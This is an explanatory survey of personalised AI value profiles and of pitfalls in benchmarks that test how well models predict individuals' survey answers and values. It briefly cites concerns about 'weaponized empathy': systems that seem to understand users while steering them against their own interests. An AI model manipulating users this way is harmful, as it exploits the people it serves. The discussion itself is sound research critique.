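Value profiles raise privacy concerns because they can reveal someone's religion or politics, and a system that infers them from conversations may never ask permission. Such a system can also collect information about people who have never used it. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study, for example, talked about her mother's politics. In that study, 14 of the 20 participants said they weren't uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their own conversations, but 17 worried about companies building value profiles. Asking users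 directly about their values would avoid some of these problems, though Kirk and colleagues note that it takes effort and may reinforce selection biases more than silent inference does.

A profile can also be used to manipulate the person it describes. A company that knows a man worries about his family's safety can use that worry to sell him insurance he doesn't need. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept that advice fitted to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, and that no change to their method would remove the danger. They call for informed consent that users can withdraw, and for companies to disclose when they have tailored content to a user's values. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for systems that seem to understand users but steer them against their own interests.

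Personalised advice may also reinforce what people already think. Kirk and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in individuals and polarisation in society. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) also warns of echo chambers, and adds that people with more technical skill may get most of the benefits. These arguments rely heavily on experience with social media and recommender systems. They are good reasons to look for harm from personalised chatbots, but they don't show how much harm there is.

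The residency example shows how reinforcement could happen. The user already ranked achievement and independence highly, and every personalised version of the model advised leaving. A good friend might have given the same advice, but might also have asked who would deliver the neighbours' medicine. The user's values can't determine how much the neighbours' needs should count, because the neighbours would also be worse off if the user left.

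*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, proposes a three-tier policy in which users can personalise a model within limits set by governments and companies. The policy would help prevent dangerous or illegal uses, but it offers little guidance on the residency, since either choice is legal and defensible.

A more practical safeguard is for the assistant to state its assumption. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompts told the model to take a clear side in two to four sentences without naming the values, so a user could not tell that a score for independence had influenced the recommendation. The assistant could instead say that it was putting the user's independence ahead of the neighbours' reliance on them, and what it would recommend if the user ranked the two the other way round. The user could then correct a mistaken profile before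 acting on the advice.

An assistant may not need a stored profile. In 10,000 first messages from real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice, and 23 of these involved a clear conflict of values. They consider this a low estimate, because conflicts can also come up later in a conversation or during other tasks. But if conflicts are anywhere near this rare, then each time one comes up, an assistant could ask the user which value matters more.

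## What can make a test of individual values misleading?

In the study by Park and colleagues, the AI interviewer asked people whether they were married, a question that is also in the General Social Survey (GSS). A model given the interview can answer that survey question correctly by copying what the person said. Comparing the model with a baseline that uses the majority answer or another person's profile won't reveal the problem, because copying scores higher than either.

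### Answers already in the prompt

To remove this overlap, Park and colleagues paired every GSS question with every interview question and used GPT-4.1 to check whether each of the 54,694 pairs asked for the same information. The researchers confirmed 24 overlapping GSS questions by hand and found two more among the pairs GPT-4.1 had marked as uncertain. A human coder who checked 500 pairs found another. They removed all 27, including a question about the person's star sign, because the interviewer had asked for a birthday.

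The interview simulations scored 72.4% on all 177 questions and 69.4% on the 150 left after removing the 27 that overlapped, so they got about 89% of those 27 right.

An interview can also reveal the answer to a question that the interviewer never asked. For example, someone asked about their health may say they are too ill to work, which tells the model that they don't have a job. Park and colleagues call this *retrieval*, because the model only has to find the answer. In *inference*, the model works out an answer that the person never gave, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the interviews and labelled how often each kind of answer was available.

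| Type of question | Answer stated | Answer stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |
| All 150 questions | 10.5% | 41.4% |

Retrieval therefore raises the overall score but has little effect on questions about values. When the interview neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, simulations based on the interview were still 5 points more accurate than those based on demographic facts. However, the same model made both the predictions and the labels, so it may have used clues that it failed to label.

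A model can also infer a person's views from a group label rather than from details specific to that person. In one of the study's examples, the model infers a participant's view on the death penalty from their remark that they are very liberal. Reporting accuracy separately for stated, implied and absent answers would show how much of a score depends on each.

### Published results in the training data

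*Contamination* means that a model saw a test's questions or answers during training. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found a likely case while measuring how well models predict the share of a population that gives each answer. They express a model's accuracy as the number of random people a researcher would have to survey to do equally well:

r = V / G

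V is the variance of a single person's answer, and G is the model's squared error. Both are added up over the answer options and averaged over the questions. If 60% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. A model that predicts 70% has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, so on this question it is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents.

Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as answers from 345 respondents on 21 General Social Survey (GSS) questions, but only as informative as answers from 13 to 79 respondents on the six other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of the widely cited GSS results. Its predictions were only as informative as answers from 31 respondents on 246 questions from American polls conducted after its training, so the GSS result doesn't simply reflect skill at predicting Americans.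 But those polls may have asked harder questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from memory.

Memorizing published survey totals would help a model match the majority baseline, and memorizing each party's results would help it match a demographic lookup. The model could recall one respondent's answers only if it had memorized that person's record. Memorized totals are therefore less of a problem for a test that swaps one person's profile for another's, since they help equally with both profiles.

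Asking a model what it remembers doesn't establish whether it has learned a survey's results. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes asking three models for the published results of named survey questions and allowing "unknown" as an answer. The models declined to give figures in all 180 replies. In a separate probe, however, they correctly named the survey or the organisation behind it in 30 of 90 replies. The study concludes only that the models didn't recite the tables, and that they may still have learned the results approximately.

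Models have also memorized many questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and choose answers that produced a target score. A model filling in such a questionnaire for someone could therefore choose an overall score first and fit every answer to it, which would hide the person's inconsistencies.

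Chen and colleagues tried to reduce contamination by using GSS answers from 2016 onwards, but this is a weak safeguard for models trained after those results came out. Bang and colleagues used a stronger one, testing models on 250 questions from polls conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after developers had trained all sixteen models in the study. The models ranked almost the same as on the older surveys (a rank correlation of 0.98), so contamination may have inflated some scores without changing which models did best.

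### What the test holds back

Researchers often describe test data as "held out", but what they hold out determines what a good score means.

| What the researcher holds out | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Some of the person's answers | The model can fill gaps in what it knows about the person |
| All of the person's answers on a topic | It can apply what it knows to another area of life |
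| The person, during training | The patterns it learned apply to new people |
| Everyone's answers to a question | It can predict answers to a question nobody has asked yet |
| The person's answers on a later date | It has learned something that lasts |

Predicting the answers to randomly held-out questions is an easy test because surveys ask many similar questions together. Bang and colleagues gave models the real results for half of a poll's questions and had them predict the other half. For 61 of the 246 questions, the prompt included a result from the same group of questions, such as ratings of several politicians. On these questions, seeing the real results made the strongest models as accurate as a survey with more than five times as many respondents as before. On the other 185, the equivalent number of respondents rose by only 28% to 41% for four strong models. These are predictions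 about groups, but one person's answers can also help predict each other. A model told that a man distrusts parliament can easily predict that he distrusts the government.

Hiding a whole topic prevents most of this leakage, and Wang and colleagues did this when they tested their expert-written profiles. Park and colleagues describe two versions of their survey simulation. In one they removed only the question being predicted, and in the other they removed its whole section of the GSS.

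When the answers were collected can also affect the result. Simulations based on interviews and simulations based on survey answers predicted participants' first-round answers equally well. On answers given two weeks later, the interview simulations scored 68.5% and the survey simulations 67.7%. A likely reason for the change is that participants gave the survey answers in the prompt at the same sitting as the first-round answers the model had to predict.

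### Turning a scale into statements

Jiang and colleagues merged ten-point scales into four statements for the refined version of IndieValueCatalog and two for the polar version. They argue that ten-point answers are too fine for models to predict without a lot of noise, and that a uniform format makes training easier. Their argument is reasonable, but merging the scales changes what counts as a correct answer.

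Suppose nine people give the ratings 1 to 9, one each, and a model always predicts one point too high. It gets nobody exactly right. If we score the same predictions by the four statements, which cover 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–10, the model is right about six of the nine people, or 67%. If we score them by the two statements, it is wrong only about the person who answered 5, so it scores 89%.

Chance and majority scores also rise when there are fewer options. In GPT-4o's results on IndieValueCatalog, the format even affected whether a person's own statements or demographic facts seemed more useful. A test that converts a scale into fewer options should therefore also report the average distance on the original scale and the baselines for each format.

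Rewording a question can also change its subject. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" to make models less likely to refuse to answer. That suits a study of the models' own answers, but it could mislead in a test of one person's values, because someone may think family is very important in human life but less important in their own.

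### Prompts and sampling

Libovický compared small models' answers to 143 WVS questions with those of people in several countries, including the United States. The models either gave only a number or explained their reasoning first. For each format, Libovický tried *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and *sampling*, in which it picks words at random according to their probabilities. The table shows the mean squared difference between the answers of one model, Mistral 7B, and Americans' average answers, after rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1.

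| How Mistral answered | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

By the same measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart. So the way a researcher collected Mistral's answers could make them seem about as close to Americans' answers as some Western countries' answers are to each other, or much further away than Germans' answers are from Iranians'.

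Matching the averages also doesn't show that a model's opinions fit together as people's do. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once across people in the survey and once across repeated runs of the model. The *self-correlation distance* measures how much two sets of correlations differ. It was between 0.64 and 0.95 for pairs of countries, but about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. With the method that best matched Americans' averages, Mistral's distance was 1.62 because its opinions were more strongly correlated than people's.

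The measure calculates correlations across repeated runs of one model, which aren't different people. Each run also included all the questions in one conversation, so the model could make its later answers agree with its earlier ones. A test of individual prediction should instead calculate the correlations across simulated people, as Park and colleagues did.

Libovický recommends having models reason before answering and collecting at least 100 sampled answers, whereas most earlier studies used one to ten. Estimating a distribution may require that many, but predicting one person's most likely answer should take fewer. Huang and Lee ran each prompt ten times and used the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always gave the same answer across runs, with agreement of about 0.97 (1 is perfect). GPT-5.4-mini's agreement was only 0.60 on the question about vaccine safety.

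The order of facts in a prompt can change a model's score. When Huang and Lee moved a person's political party from the end of the profile to the beginning, GPT-5.4-mini's weighted kappa (Cohen's kappa with partial credit for near misses) for confidence in vaccine oversight rose by 0.16. This closed more than half of the gap between the model and a regression given the same facts. The same change raised Claude's score by 0.12 but had no clear effect on Gemini's.

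A higher kappa doesn't always mean smaller errors, because kappa can also rise when predictions become more varied. In 8 of the 23 comparisons where a prompt change raised kappa, squared error also rose. Researchers should therefore try several prompts, choose one using people who aren't in the final test, and report how much the scores varied.

### Easy questions and rare answers

Suppose a test has 40 yes/no questions. On 20 of them, 90% of people give the same answer, and on the other 20 the split is 55 to 45. Always guessing the majority answer scores 72.5%. A model that also gets 90% on the easy questions but 70% on the contested ones scores 80%. If the researcher had chosen 35 easy questions and 5 contested ones, guessing the majority answer would have scored 85.6% and the model 87.5%. The model's lead would have shrunk from 7.5 points to 1.9, even though it was no worse at telling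 people apart.

Reporting contested questions separately solves this problem, provided the researcher uses other respondents' answers to decide which questions are contested. Results for individual questions are also useful. In Bang and colleagues' study, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error on the older surveys.

Even on a contested question, overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognize people with the less common view. If 60% of people support a policy, a model that predicts support for everyone is 60% accurate but gets every opponent wrong. Accuracy among opponents would expose this, but a model that predicts opposition for everyone would score 100% on that measure. The test needs to report accuracy for supporters and opponents separately, or the average of the two, which is 50% for either strategy.

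A model can have low accuracy on rare answers even if it reasons well from the evidence. If the evidence about each person who opposes a policy suggests a 70% chance that they support it, the best prediction for each is support, which is wrong every time. A comparison with an average person's profile, like the one Xu and colleagues made for VISTA, is therefore more informative than the raw score.

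### When another model is the judge

Survey answers are easy to score, but to score advice, researchers have to determine which values it expresses. They often use a language model for this. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to rate the values in their personalised advice. The ratings are only useful if the person receiving the advice would see the same values in it.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people differ in the values they see in the same post. In the study, 1,079 Americans rated how strongly posts from X expressed each of the 19 Schwartz values. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The table shows the average rank correlation between two sets of ratings of the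 same post.

| Whose ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Two people | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| One person and GPT-4o trained on posts people agreed about | 0.294 |
| One person and a model personalised to them | 0.334 |

These correlations understate how much people agree. Most ratings were zero, so small differences can change the ranking a lot. The calculation also leaves out cases where two people agree that a post expresses no values.

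The trained model agreed with people better than they agreed with one another, but it could have done this by predicting the consensus rather than reading posts as each person would. A consensus prediction leaves out individual raters' quirks, so it can match one person's ratings better than a second person's ratings do, even if the model knows nothing about the first person. The personalised model also used each person's answers to 25 extra questions about values in posts. Its gain from 0.294 to 0.334 is therefore better evidence that a model can learn how an individual reads posts, although some of the gain may come from improvements that would help with everyone. Giving the model another person's 25 answers would show how much of the gain is general.

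A reader's own values can affect which values they see in a text. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Two users could therefore disagree about whether the same advice expresses achievement, even if a model gives it a single score for that value.

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) found even less agreement in *Taking a SEAT*. Five computer science students labelled the values in 50 comments by Dutch residents about energy policy, and their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.014). Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score for predicting a student's value labels rose from 0.22 to 0.35 when it was also given that student's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the same comment and nine similar ones. With five students, the result only suggests that this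 might work. The method is also demanding, because the person has to label each new text before the model can predict which values they see in it.

It is safest to ask the people whose values the text is supposed to fit, as Yun and colleagues did when participants rated answers written in their place. If that costs too much, researchers can have each person rate a small sample and check whether the judge agrees with their ratings.

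### Who and what is missing

Park and colleagues interviewed only people in the United States, and only in English. People without a high school diploma made up 2.3% of participants, compared with a target of 10.6%. More than a quarter of the people eligible for the second round didn't complete it. The results may therefore not apply to people who find long surveys difficult, who may also answer less consistently.

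IndieValueCatalog covers far more countries, but it puts everyone's answers into English sentences. A model's score for an Egyptian respondent doesn't show how well the model would do if she described her values in Arabic. Models also seem to be less accurate for some populations. In Bang and colleagues' study, the best model was worth 49 respondents on the new polls, which came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, but only 13 to 17 on surveys of populations with less presence online, including Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro.

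Missing answers can bias a test even when the sample of people is good. In IndieValueCatalog, a researcher who kept only complete records would lose five people out of six. Scoring only the questions each person answered keeps more people, but leaves out the views they didn't want to give or hadn't formed. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone missing one of the demographic facts in the prompt. Researchers should at least compare the people they drop with those they keep. Where the survey records "don't know" or a refusal, they could ask the model to predict those responses too.

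### Consent from the people in the data

The World Values Survey's licence lets researchers use its data for free but not redistribute it. But this permission doesn't show that respondents expected anyone to use their answers to train a model to predict individuals. Jiang and colleagues write that researchers who study individual values should be transparent with participants and get their informed consent.

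Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out a consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that they would build models to simulate how each person might behave, that they couldn't guarantee anonymity, and that future models might infer more from the same data. Participants can withdraw their data for 25 years after the study.

Letting people withdraw from a test makes it harder to compare models over time. If some do, later models are scored on a slightly different group, and the people who leave may be the ones who value privacy most. Researchers can keep the comparison fair by saving each model's score for each person and recalculating the older averages without anyone who has withdrawn.
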